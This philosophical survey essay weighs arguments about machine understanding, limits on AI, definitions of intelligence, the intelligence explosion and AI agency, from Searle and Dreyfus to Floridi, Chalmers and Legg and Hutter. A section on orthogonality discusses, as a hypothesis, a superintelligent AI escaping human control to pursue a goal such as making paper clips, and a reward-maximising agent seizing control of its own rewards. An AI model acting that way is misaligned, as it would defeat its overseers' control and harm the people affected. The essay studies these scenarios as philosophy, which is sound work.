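Searle's inference still fails if the man memorises the rules, because things can happen inside a man without being true of him. His immune system can distinguish a virus it has met before from a new one, though he can't. In 1982 Searle gave a better answer. He accepted that wholes can have properties their parts lack, as water is liquid though no molecule is, but he objected that neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. He may be right, but defenders of the systems reply deny this. The story about the room shows only that the man doesn't understand, so to reach a conclusion about the system, Searle has to rely on his premise that form is not enough for meaning.

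Meaning might come from something besides form, though. The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbol for a hamburger has some connection with hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to something because of the causal connections between them. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese characters, and he doesn't know that they come from a camera or that his output moves an arm. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply has given up strong AI by accepting that handling symbols is not enough.

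The robot reply does give up the claim that a program alone can understand, but someone who wants to build a thinking machine could accept this and still hold that a program with the right connections to the world understands. Searle's version of the robot shows again that the man inside doesn't understand, but defenders of the reply never claimed that he did.

In the most extreme case, a computer simulates every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and shuts valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation would copy the pattern of the signals but leave out the brain's power to cause mental states. Dennett asked what this power does, given that a machine could control a body just as well without it.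 Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on different principles. But we can tell the two locomotives apart by looking inside for a boiler, whereas Searle gives no way to tell which machines have the power he has in mind, except by whether they are made the way brains are.

So the Chinese room makes a strong case that good answers don't prove understanding, and that running the right program isn't enough to guarantee it. It doesn't show that computers can never understand anything. Searle himself says that a machine could think, since brains are machines and they think. He says a digital computer could too, if the term covers everything that fits the description of some program, because people also fit such descriptions. He denies only that anything thinks solely because it runs a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's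 *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the causal role it plays, not because of what it is made of.

Searle's Chinese room argument also doesn't limit what computers can do. The man in the room answers every question perfectly, and Searle told Dennett that a robot controlled by a system of beer cans "could, in principle, simulate human behavior exactly" without having any mental states. A Singularitarian who cares only about behaviour can accept all of this.

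### Does a computer compute by itself?

A decade later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle decided that he had conceded too much. The Chinese room argument assumes that a computer really does handle symbols. He now argued that this too depends on an observer, the claim he would use against Bostrom and Floridi in 2014. The physical facts about a computer's voltages don't determine which of them are symbols. Engineers choose which voltage counts as a one, and they could have used water pressure instead, or cats that strain at a leash and pull open a gate.

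Searle concludes that any object with enough parts fits the description of any program, if we can assign the symbols as we please. For example, he says the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it matches WordStar's structure.

The obvious reply is that the wall matches WordStar only after somebody has picked out the pattern. In a real computer, pressing a different key would have produced a different letter, but the wall has nothing like this. Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation, which requires the right causes and effects, could probably exclude walls. Preston separates the claim about walls from the claim that symbols depend on an observer, and points out that Searle thought the second raised a more fundamental problem. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) answers several of Searle's arguments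 for the second claim.

Even if Searle's deeper claim is true, it proves less than he wanted. The causes and effects in a computer are real whatever anyone calls them, and an intelligence explosion would need nothing else. The claim also weakens the use of his argument against machines. If "computer" is only a description that people apply to a physical object, then calling an object a computer doesn't show that it has no mind, just as calling a brain a computer doesn't show that the brain has none. Whether a rack of chips can think would then depend on its physical powers, and Searle says only that nobody has shown those are the right ones.

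### Skills that nobody can write down

Dreyfus's main argument, unlike his complaint about first steps, would set a limit on performance. He made it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drawing on philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein. For example, the rule that restaurant customers should leave a tip doesn't apply if the fire alarm has gone off, or in Japan, or if the waiter is your brother, and nobody could list every exception. To apply the rule, a person has to see which features of the situation matter. A second rule for picking out those features would need a third rule for applying it, and so on. According to Dreyfus, people avoid this regress because they can see what matters from a background of habits, bodily skills and concerns, most of which they have never put into words. He concluded that a computer given only explicit facts and rules could not behave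 as people do.

Schank's restaurant program was a good target for Dreyfus, who observed that it could output whether the customer had eaten the hamburger but not whether the waitress had walked to the table forwards or backwards. Nobody had thought to put in the program that waitresses walk forwards, and no author would mention it in a story.

Later experience supported him. In 1984 researchers began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as explicit statements. They accumulated millions of statements but did not produce a machine with the common sense of an ordinary adult.

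The argument in this form doesn't apply to programs that learn from data, because nobody has to write the background down. A neural network still follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them are about waitresses.

Dreyfus saw this himself, and in later work he raised a different difficulty about networks. Any set of examples fits many generalisations. People mostly generalise in the same way because they have similar bodies, needs and upbringings. A network has none of these, so it may generalise from a similarity that no person would care about. He liked to tell a possibly apocryphal story about a network trained to recognise photographs containing tanks. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network learnt to recognise the weather instead and failed on new photographs.

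Text turned out to contain much more of the human background than this objection allows for. People with bodies wrote the billions of sentences that a language model trains on, and those sentences reflect what people find similar, relevant or too obvious to mention. A current model handles the waitress example easily. But the model that knew rock climbing slang could not talk convincingly to climbers about fear, which is the kind of failure Dreyfus would have expected.

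Dreyfus was therefore right about programs built from explicit rules, decades before most people in the field admitted it. His argument against machines that learn is a useful prediction about where they will go wrong, but it falls well short of showing that there are things they can never do. The remedy it suggests is a body and a life among people, so a robot that learnt by acting in the world would be a step towards it.

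### Brains as complex systems

If nobody can write down the rules of human conduct, engineers might try to model the brain that produces it. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that this is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system, and that mathematics can't model such systems well enough for a computer to reproduce what they do. They conclude that no machine will ever have human-level general intelligence.

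Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when the interactions among its parts change as it develops, its surroundings keep feeding in energy and disturbances, and tiny differences grow. A clock is complicated but not complex in this sense, because its parts always interact in the same way. A complex system's past is also not a representative sample of its future, which matters for machine learning because a program that learns from examples needs examples that represent what it will meet later. They treat conversation as a central case, since each remark changes the situation in which the speakers choose the next one.

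They are right that nobody can predict what a particular person will say in the tenth minute of a conversation, but a machine can hold a conversation without predicting this. It has to say something a person might reasonably say. Similarly, a weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Oxford three months from today, but it can generate three months of believable Oxford weather.

Turing made this reply in 1950 to a similar objection, that a digital computer moves in steps whereas the nervous system varies continuously, so a small error in information about the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what happens next. He answered that an interrogator couldn't take advantage of this difference. His example was the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine that gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer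 for the value of π, but it could pick at random from values such as 3.12, 3.13 and 3.14, with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator could not tell the two machines apart.

Landgrebe and Smith also assume that a machine can match an ability only by modeling the system that has it. But AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess player without modeling a player's brain. People who reject thinking machines also disagree about whether brains can be simulated. Searle considers it obvious that a computer can simulate the brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market, because he holds that a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a series of steps. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that nobody can describe a brain that precisely. They could be right, and that would matter a good deal to anyone who, like Chalmers,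 hopes to create AI by brain emulation.

Their conclusion, unlike Searle's, is about what machines can do, so evidence counts against it. In 2022 they claimed that machines would not master human language. The three-player Turing tests of 2025 and 2026 don't completely refute this, because the conversations were written and lasted at most 15 minutes. But conversations of that length already have the features that were supposed to make conversation impossible for a machine.

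### A proof about learning

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues gave a more exact argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so a program with human-like behaviour could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

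They imagine an engineer who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people respond to situations. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program of limited size that responds as a person might noticeably more often than a program that responds at random. They show that a method that did this efficiently would also efficiently solve problems that computer scientists call NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe that none exists. With known methods, the number of steps tends to grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. If each additional item doubles the number of steps, 10 items take about a thousand steps, while 100 items would take a computer that does a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

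Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in the same year that the proof assumes, without justification, that the responses could follow any pattern. Some patterns are infeasible to learn, such as the output of a good cipher, which looks random to anyone without the key. But the proof doesn't show that the particular patterns in human behaviour are among them. A problem that is hard in general can still have easy cases. Sudoku is NP-hard when the grid can be any size, but computers solve newspaper puzzles in a fraction of a second.

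Guerzhoy names two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to prove theorems about, which nobody has given. It would also have to account for the biases of actual learning systems, which all favour some patterns over others and may favour the ones that occur in human behaviour.

Children learn human behaviour in a few years, so the task can't be hopeless for every learner. Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that children start with brains that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape, and that engineers don't have that long. This is a reasonable point, but it isn't part of the theorem, and it leaves open how much of that work engineers can skip by training on what people have already written. The theorem is a sound warning that no learning method can succeed on every possible task, but it sets no limit on how well machines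 can learn human behaviour.

### Life and resistance

The remaining arguments start from the difference between machines and living things. Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that general intelligence requires the ability to set one's own goals, which only living things have. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, assembles them, and maintains the conditions in which they work. Its basic goal is to keep doing this, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm works towards a target that a person chose. Jaeger thinks this is true even of language models, because their designers gave them the task of completing text, however indirectly that task shapes what they do. He concludes that no algorithm will have general intelligence, and that if anyone ever creates an artificial form of it, it will come from a biological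 laboratory.

The most natural reply is that evolution explains the bacterium's behaviour. It swims towards food because its ancestors survived by doing so, and it had no more choice about this than a program has about its target. Jaeger can answer that the bacterium still benefits from its own behaviour, while a program gains nothing by reaching its target. This difference is real, and it may matter a great deal to whether machines can have interests or feelings. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, describes a similar dispute about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds that consciousness is inseparable from biological life, whereas Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google maintain that life itself is "inherently computational".

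But the difference doesn't limit what machines can accomplish. Jaeger grants that algorithms may outdo people at particular cognitive tasks. He says that they will not surpass us in general intelligence, but he defines that to include setting one's own goals. A machine would fail his definition even if it made every scientific discovery people asked for, or designed its own successor on its owners' instructions. Like Lucas, he has defined his terms in a way that excludes the machine a Singularitarian fears.

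Jaeger makes one claim about performance. Organisms live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems have no exact definition. Algorithms, he says, are confined to a small world of data in which everything has already been defined, so they can't cope with ambiguity or find new ways to represent a problem. This is a new form of Dreyfus's worry about relevance, and it is testable. People give language models vague and ambiguous instructions every day, and the models often respond as the user intended. They also often fail, but a limit of principle should rule out any success. If Jaeger answers that the successes are only mimicry, he is making a claim about understanding rather than performance.

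The philosopher Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, bases his argument on resistance instead of Jaeger's self-manufacture. In his view, people never simply follow the rules of an activity. A piano has about 12,000 parts that determine where the hands go and which notes can be played, and pianists make music by struggling against it. Speakers argue about words while they use them, and this changes the language. Computers, he argues, only make moves in games that people have set up. They have no concerns of their own, so nothing troubles them and they have nothing to resist. Noë concludes that they don't think or, strictly speaking, even compute.

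Noë also accuses Turing of a sleight of hand. He argues that a computer needs inputs that somebody can specify exactly, and that typed text meets this condition but speech, which he compares to dancing, does not. In his view, Turing left out the part of language that machines can't handle by confining the test to typed messages. But a recording turns speech into a list of numbers, and programs now listen and reply aloud. Noë might say that a recording misses what matters in a conversation between people who share a room and a history. It certainly misses something, but he would need to show that a machine couldn't hold a conversation without it.

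Noë's evidence that machines have no concerns is that they "make no new games" and "invent no new language". The claim about games is false if it means that machines can't perform the task of inventing one. In 2007 the researcher Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented Yavalath, a board game in which a player wins by getting four pieces in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. A publisher sells it, and people enjoy playing it. Noë could reply that Ludi didn't want to play Yavalath and wasn't bored with existing games. That is surely true, but then Ludi lacked a motive for inventing a game rather than the ability to do it.

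## What does each side take intelligence to be?

Whether a program is intelligent when it invents a good board game without wanting to play it depends on what intelligence is. Someone who judges by results would credit the program with a little, while someone who requires understanding would say it has none. The people in this dispute start from different answers to such questions:

| | One quantity or many? | A matter of degree? | Results or understanding? | Are humans the measure? |
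|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Many "intellectual activities" | Yes | Results | Yes, the cleverest person sets the bar |
| Bostrom | Several forms, though his model of growth uses one number | Yes | Results | Only as a landmark on a longer scale |
| Chalmers | One for convenience, but a single ability will do | Yes | Results | Yes, along with the mouse |
| Searle | He takes no position | Yes, but a computer running a program has none | Understanding | No, other things could have a brain's powers |
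| Dreyfus | Many practical skills | Yes, but rule-following programs are not on the way to it | Skilled performance, which requires a sense of what matters | Largely, because human bodies and concerns shape the skills |
| Floridi | Many | Machines have none | Understanding | Largely |

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a mind superintelligent if it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. It could do so by thinking faster, thinking better, or combining many smaller minds. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert, so Dreyfus accepted degrees of skill. But he denied that a program following rules was at an early stage of the same development. Searle also accepted degrees of understanding. He wrote in 1980 that his own understanding of German was incomplete, but that a computer's understanding was zero.

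### Adding zeros

Floridi also holds that machines have no intelligence, rather than a low level of it. He writes that smart technologies have "the intelligence of an abacus", and reminds people who expect it to grow that adding any number of zeros gives zero. If he is right, a series of machines that each improve on the last by 10 per cent will never gain any intelligence, because each increase is 10 per cent of zero.

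The arithmetic is correct, but the argument works only if the intelligence of a whole is the sum of the intelligence of its parts. A single nerve cell understands nothing, yet a human brain made of about 86 billion of them understands a good deal. The first living things understood nothing either, so intelligence must have arisen from creatures that had none. So Floridi needs a reason why computers differ from cells in this respect. He says nobody seems able to explain how a conscious, intelligent being might emerge from a Turing machine. That is true, but nobody can fully explain how one emerges from nerve cells either, and Floridi himself stresses how little we understand about brains.

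His more recent remarks make the zero harder to defend. In a 2025 interview published by Public Seminar, he said that dolphins, dogs, cats and birds have some level of semantics, meaning that signs stand for something to them, though as far as we know only people use language to make sense of the world. He also said he had counted more than twenty kinds of intelligence, including mathematical, visual and social. If there are so many kinds, and animals can have partial understanding, it is not obvious that a machine must score zero on all of them.

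Floridi answers that a computer works by form alone. He asks us to imagine a person and a machine assembling a million-piece jigsaw from opposite sides of a transparent screen. The person sees a painting emerge, while the machine detects only white pieces and fits them by shape. This repeats Searle's premise that handling symbols by their form is not enough for meaning. Anyone who accepts that premise will agree about the zero, but the remark about adding zeros gives no further reason to accept it.

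The remark also doesn't refute Good, whose argument requires only that machines perform better and better. Floridi expects "increasingly smart machines" to take over more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability, so something is evidently growing, even if it should not be called intelligence.

### Is there a ladder of intelligence?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is not a single quantity. He complains that people picture a ladder with small animals near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligent machines above them. But nobody can rank a gorilla, a parrot, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

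That conclusion doesn't follow. We may be unable to say whether a sprinter or a weightlifter is the better athlete, but someone who beats both at everything is better than either. Likewise, a machine that surpassed people in every mental ability would be more intelligent on any reasonable scale. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, and Bostrom's requires nearly as much.

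Kelly's better objection is that no such machine will exist. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, and a tool that does many jobs does each worse than a specialised tool. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects a great variety of artificial minds, each better than people in some ways and worse in others.

Trade-offs like these are severe when resources are fixed. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a data centre can hold many specialised programs and another that chooses between them. General language models also translate better than many older programs built only for translation, so a general tool isn't always worse than a specialised one. Kelly is right that nothing guarantees a machine that is better at everything. But he accepts that machines will solve problems people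 cannot, and a machine could transform the world despite a few serious weaknesses.

### Intelligence and its situation

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, published a different objection the same year in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a person's intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long on the sea floor. Children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities. People with extremely high IQs seldom achieve much more than people with moderately high ones, because their circumstances limit them. Most of our ability to solve problems, he wrote, lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. He concluded that no single mind, human or artificial, could design one much more intelligent than itself,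 because that work is done slowly by civilisation as a whole.

Chollet is right that a brilliant mind in isolation would achieve little, and this counts against stories in which a machine in a sealed room becomes all-powerful just by thinking. But brains matter as well as circumstances. In the 1930s and 1940s, American psychologists brought up chimpanzees in their own homes, and one of them, Viki, learnt to say only about four words. Nor would an AI begin in isolation. Language models train on much of what civilisation has written down, and many copies can work alongside people and each other. If civilisation designs new minds, adding millions of artificial researchers to it might speed up the work. Judging whether it would requires returning to the evidence about research effort and bottlenecks.

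Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. He inferred that intelligence only makes sense in relation to particular problems. The theorem doesn't apply to the best-known formal definition of intelligence, which gives some problems more weight than others.

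### A formula for intelligence

That definition comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They examined definitions that experts had given of human intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

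Here π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person. An environment μ is anything the agent can interact with and a computer could simulate, such as a game or a maze. The environment sends the agent rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

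If one environment takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 15, their weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768. An agent that earns half the possible reward in only the simple environment scores 512 times as much as one that earns the full reward in only the complex environment. This is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below an elementary program that records which of its actions have led to rewards. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern in anything else.

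They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent person would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but nobody would think 58 is the better answer. The no free lunch theorem assumes that every environment counts equally, so it does not apply when environments are weighted unequally.

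This definition doesn't use people as the standard for intelligence. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The definition doesn't count inner understanding separately, because the formula already includes any improvement it makes to an agent's results, and they regard understanding that makes no improvement as irrelevant to their purpose. They even accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it worked well enough. Not everyone who defines intelligence by its results would agree. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes a later definition by Pei Wang, who requires a system to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", which would exclude the table.

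The formula ranks all possible agents on a single scale, but it doesn't prove that the scale is the right one. A decathlon also reduces ten abilities to one number, using points tables that officials chose. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, because an agent might spend its life in complicated surroundings. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that changing the language can change the scores so much that they called the measure "entirely subjective". No one can calculate the scores exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. So Legg and Hutter show that "more intelligent" can have a precise meaning, but they don't refute Kelly's claim that no single ladder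 of intelligence exists in nature.

### Does an explosion need a single scale?

Chalmers expected this objection and restated his argument without intelligence. The new version requires an ability G that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. People must also be able to create a system with more G than they have. Finally, large enough increases in G must bring increases in some ability H that we care about. His example of G is programming ability, and H could be some kind of reasoning. If all this is true and nothing intervenes, both abilities explode.

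The connection between G and H can be quite loose. Suppose G must grow a thousandfold for H to grow a hundredfold. If G grows by 10 per cent each generation, H will take 73 generations to grow a hundredfold, instead of the 49 it would take if it grew as fast as G. G may not even have to raise H in the same machine. For example, better designers might be no happier than worse ones, but they might be better at creating happy machines.

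This answers Kelly's claim that intelligence is not one thing, because programming ability can increase whether or not intelligence is one thing. It also answers Daniel Dennett's objection that any measure people devise will be centred on people. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter.

But the restated argument depends on G and H rising together, and Chalmers calls it an open question how far they would. If machines became extraordinarily good at programming and no better at science, diplomacy or war, that would be an explosion of a kind, but hardly the one Singularitarians expect. The uneven acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues expect would be a limited version of this.

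### What the test scores show

People who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this with a common factor called g, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Language models show a similar pattern. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the results of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation.

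In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found the same general pattern in a wider range of tests. The main difference between models was general capability, so a model that was good at one thing was usually good at the rest. He also found a second, smaller difference, which he called "Claudiness". Models with a lot of it, especially Claude models, were good at multi-step tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch's Capabilities Index gives each model a single score. That is a reasonable summary if general capability dominates, but the index can't be evidence that it does, because it is built on that assumption.

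A common factor need not be a single underlying ability. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Chalmers cites as a critic of g, showed that a general factor also appears when each test draws on many independent abilities, as long as the tests overlap in the abilities they use. Among language models there is an even simpler explanation, which is that newer models have more training of almost every kind. Similarly, newer computers have faster processors, more memory and sharper screens than older ones, so one factor would explain much of the variation between computers, even though speed, memory and sharpness are different things.

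Still, Chalmers's argument requires only that abilities rise together, whatever the reason, and so far the tested ones mostly have. This is evidence against Kelly's picture of many specialised minds with little in common. It is weaker evidence about the future, because developers now deliberately improve all these abilities, and an AI that concentrated on its own programming might not improve the rest.

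The common factor also doesn't reveal weaknesses that all models share, because it describes only the differences between them. If every model were hopeless at the same task, their scores on it would hardly vary, and the factor could still explain 85 per cent of the variation in the rest. Abilities that are hard to test, such as talking convincingly to climbers about fear, don't appear in it. A model can score well overall and still have weaknesses like these, so Kelly was right to expect machines whose abilities look strangely uneven by human standards.

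### Does the argument for danger change the subject?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. They examine an argument with two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal, so a superintelligent machine's only goal might be to make paper clips.

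Müller and Cannon say that the first premise concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. If the machine has general intelligence, it can reflect on its goal and might see that paper clips don't matter or that killing people is wrong. If it has only instrumental intelligence, they doubt that it would become superintelligent in the sense the first premise requires. Either way, one of the premises fails. They accept that instrumental AI could still do great damage if people design or use it badly.

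A defender of the argument can reply by using one definition throughout, such as Legg and Hutter's. An agent that achieves goals in a very wide range of environments could be hard to control, and the definition doesn't require it to question those goals. Legg and Hutter describe a theoretical agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score on their measure and only maximises reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can do the computations it requires, but it shows that the two premises are consistent.

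The machine could also be very good at moral reasoning without being motivated by it. A successful con artist understands honesty better than most people do, but still lies. The charge of changing the subject therefore fails. To sustain it, Müller and Cannon would need to show that a sufficiently capable reasoner must act on its moral conclusions, which philosophers have disputed at least since Hume and Kant.

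It does point to a real assumption, though, that a machine's abilities can keep growing while its goal stays the same. Legg and Hutter mention one way this could go wrong. A perfect agent with complete control over its own rewards would give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs. Without any moral reflection, such a machine might stop making paper clips.

### "Too meaningless to deserve discussion"

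Floridi hopes to avoid most of these questions. He considers the quarrel between Singularitarians and AItheists pointless, and cites Turing's remark that the question "Can machines think?" is "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Turing wrote that if ordinary usage fixes the meaning of "machine" and "think", we could find out whether machines can think by taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one about how well a computer could do in the imitation game. But he added that he could not "altogether abandon the original form of the problem", since people would disagree about whether the replacement was a good one. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one", and answered only that it need not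 trouble us if a machine does well in the game anyway.

The remark supports Floridi against people who agree on everything a machine does but still argue over whether to call it thinking. He similarly says that if "thinking" just means performing tasks by processing data, the debate is merely linguistic. But if the question is meaningless, so is the claim that machines cannot think, which Floridi keeps making. He states in the same article that machines are not conscious or intelligent, and he told Public Seminar that Searle was "absolutely right" to call computers syntactic engines.

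Floridi can give up the quotation and defend his answer, but he would then have to explain what would count as evidence that a machine understands something. If he keeps the quotation instead, he would have to give up his answer and judge machines by their performance, as Turing did. The programs that passed for human in 2025 would then count in the machines' favour.

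## Is AI better described as agency without intelligence?

Floridi says machines have no intelligence at all, yet he expects them to take over more and more tasks that people need intelligence to do. He reconciles these claims by describing AI as a new kind of agency, an ability to act successfully without understanding anything. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of his book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he considers the name "artificial intelligence" a mistake and "artificial agency" more accurate. On this account, Singularitarians wrongly infer intelligence from success, while AItheists wrongly infer that a system without intelligence can't do anything worth worrying about.

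### Three criteria for an agent

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and his Oxford colleague J. W. Sanders proposed three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** an agent responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

None of these requires consciousness, free will or beliefs. Floridi and Sanders wanted to be able to call a program's actions good or evil without first settling whether it has a mind. They added that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the features an observer chooses to consider.

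In 1961, the British researcher Donald Michie described a machine that shows why the level matters. It played noughts and crosses using about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face, filled with coloured beads that stood for possible moves. Michie chose each move by taking a bead at random from the box for the current position. He added beads of the same colours after a win and removed them after a loss. An opponent who saw only the board would say that the machine adapted, because it came to respond differently to the same position. But an observer who counted the beads as part of the machine's state would see that the number of beads changed while the rule stayed the same.

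Language models are adaptable in a qualified sense. Their parameters usually stay fixed after training, but a user who asks for shorter answers will see the model behave differently for the rest of the conversation. If the earlier conversation counts as part of the input, though, the model follows one fixed procedure throughout. Systems also differ in their level of autonomy. A plain chatbot does nothing until somebody writes to it, whereas a software agent may work for hours after a single instruction.

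### The dishwasher and its box

A person washing up looks for grease, feels whether a plate is clean and handles a wine glass more gently than a saucepan. A dishwasher instead sprays everything in a closed box with hot water and detergent. This works because engineers designed the box around the spray, and because people scrape the plates, stack them where the water will reach and keep wooden spoons out. Floridi calls this kind of arrangement enveloping, after "envelope", the robotics term for the space in which a robot works.

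His jigsaw example applies the idea to symbols. The machine assembles the puzzle with the picture face down, which it can do only because somebody cut the pieces so that their shapes determine where they go. If a hundred pieces had the same outline, only a person looking at the picture could place them.

Floridi also distinguishes a task's difficulty, meaning the skill it requires, from its complexity, meaning the computation it requires. Tying a shoelace takes little computation but a good deal of skill. Enveloping turns difficult tasks into complex ones, which suit computers better. It works best when people can make a task resemble chess, where the moves exist only because of the rules. It works less well for activities like football, since people could kick a ball before anyone wrote rules about it. A contributor to the Syndicate symposium quotes Floridi as saying that AI will become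 the best player on the planet only when people can turn an activity into a game like chess.

### ChatGPT as an agent

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, extended this account to language models. He wrote that they work statistically on the form of texts to do what people do by working on the meaning. He thought calling them parrots was only partly right, because they combine their sources in new ways. He compared them instead to lazy students who assemble a coherent essay from a dozen references without understanding much.

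Floridi considers ChatGPT an agent because it can learn to act better. A sea wave also affects the world, but it can't learn to act differently. He attributed ChatGPT's improvement over its predecessor GPT-3 to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs. He wrote that people had previously known this kind of agency only in nature or in what they took to be gods and spirits.

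Floridi argued that such systems understand nothing, citing examples of their mistakes. When asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, ChatGPT failed to answer "Laura". Current models rarely make this mistake. If the mistake was evidence that ChatGPT understood nothing, then getting such questions right is at least weak evidence that later models understand something. Floridi could reply that a syntactic engine would understand nothing even if it never made a mistake. But then the example would illustrate his view without supporting it.

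In February 2025 he restated the position as a thesis about the "multiple realisability" of agency. Very different things, such as animals, companies and machines, can be agents, and AI reproduces agency rather than the intelligence of living things. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* announces a lecture in which he suggests that people stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and instead ask what kind of agents these systems are.

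### Octopuses, bacteria and the word "agent"

Some philosophers think Floridi still concedes too much. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, accepts that AI systems meet the 2004 criteria, but argues that an octopus's tentacle meets them too. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. A tentacle reacts to what it touches, can move without instructions from the brain, and stores movement patterns the octopus has learnt. When the octopus brings food to its mouth, the nerves in the tentacle determine where the tentacle bends.

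We can tell that a tentacle is fetching food rather than twitching only by looking at the rest of the animal. Figà-Talamanca concludes that the tentacle is not an agent, because an agent must both generate its own goals and pursue them. He says the same of the AI in a self-driving car, which counts as driving only because a person wants to go somewhere.

Floridi and Sanders could reply that a tentacle is an agent at one level of abstraction and part of an agent at another. Their definition allows this. But if a severed tentacle can be an agent, we learn much less about AI by calling it a form of agency than Floridi suggests.

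*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets stricter conditions for agency, drawn from theories that tie the mind to a living body. An agent must produce and maintain itself, have norms that arise from its own needs, and be the source of its interactions with the world. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It maintains itself and has its own goals, as Jaeger stressed, and it produces the movement itself. ChatGPT fails the first two, because engineers keep it running and choose what it is trained towards. It partly fails the third because it only responds to prompts, although software that lets it prompt itself brings it closer. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks.

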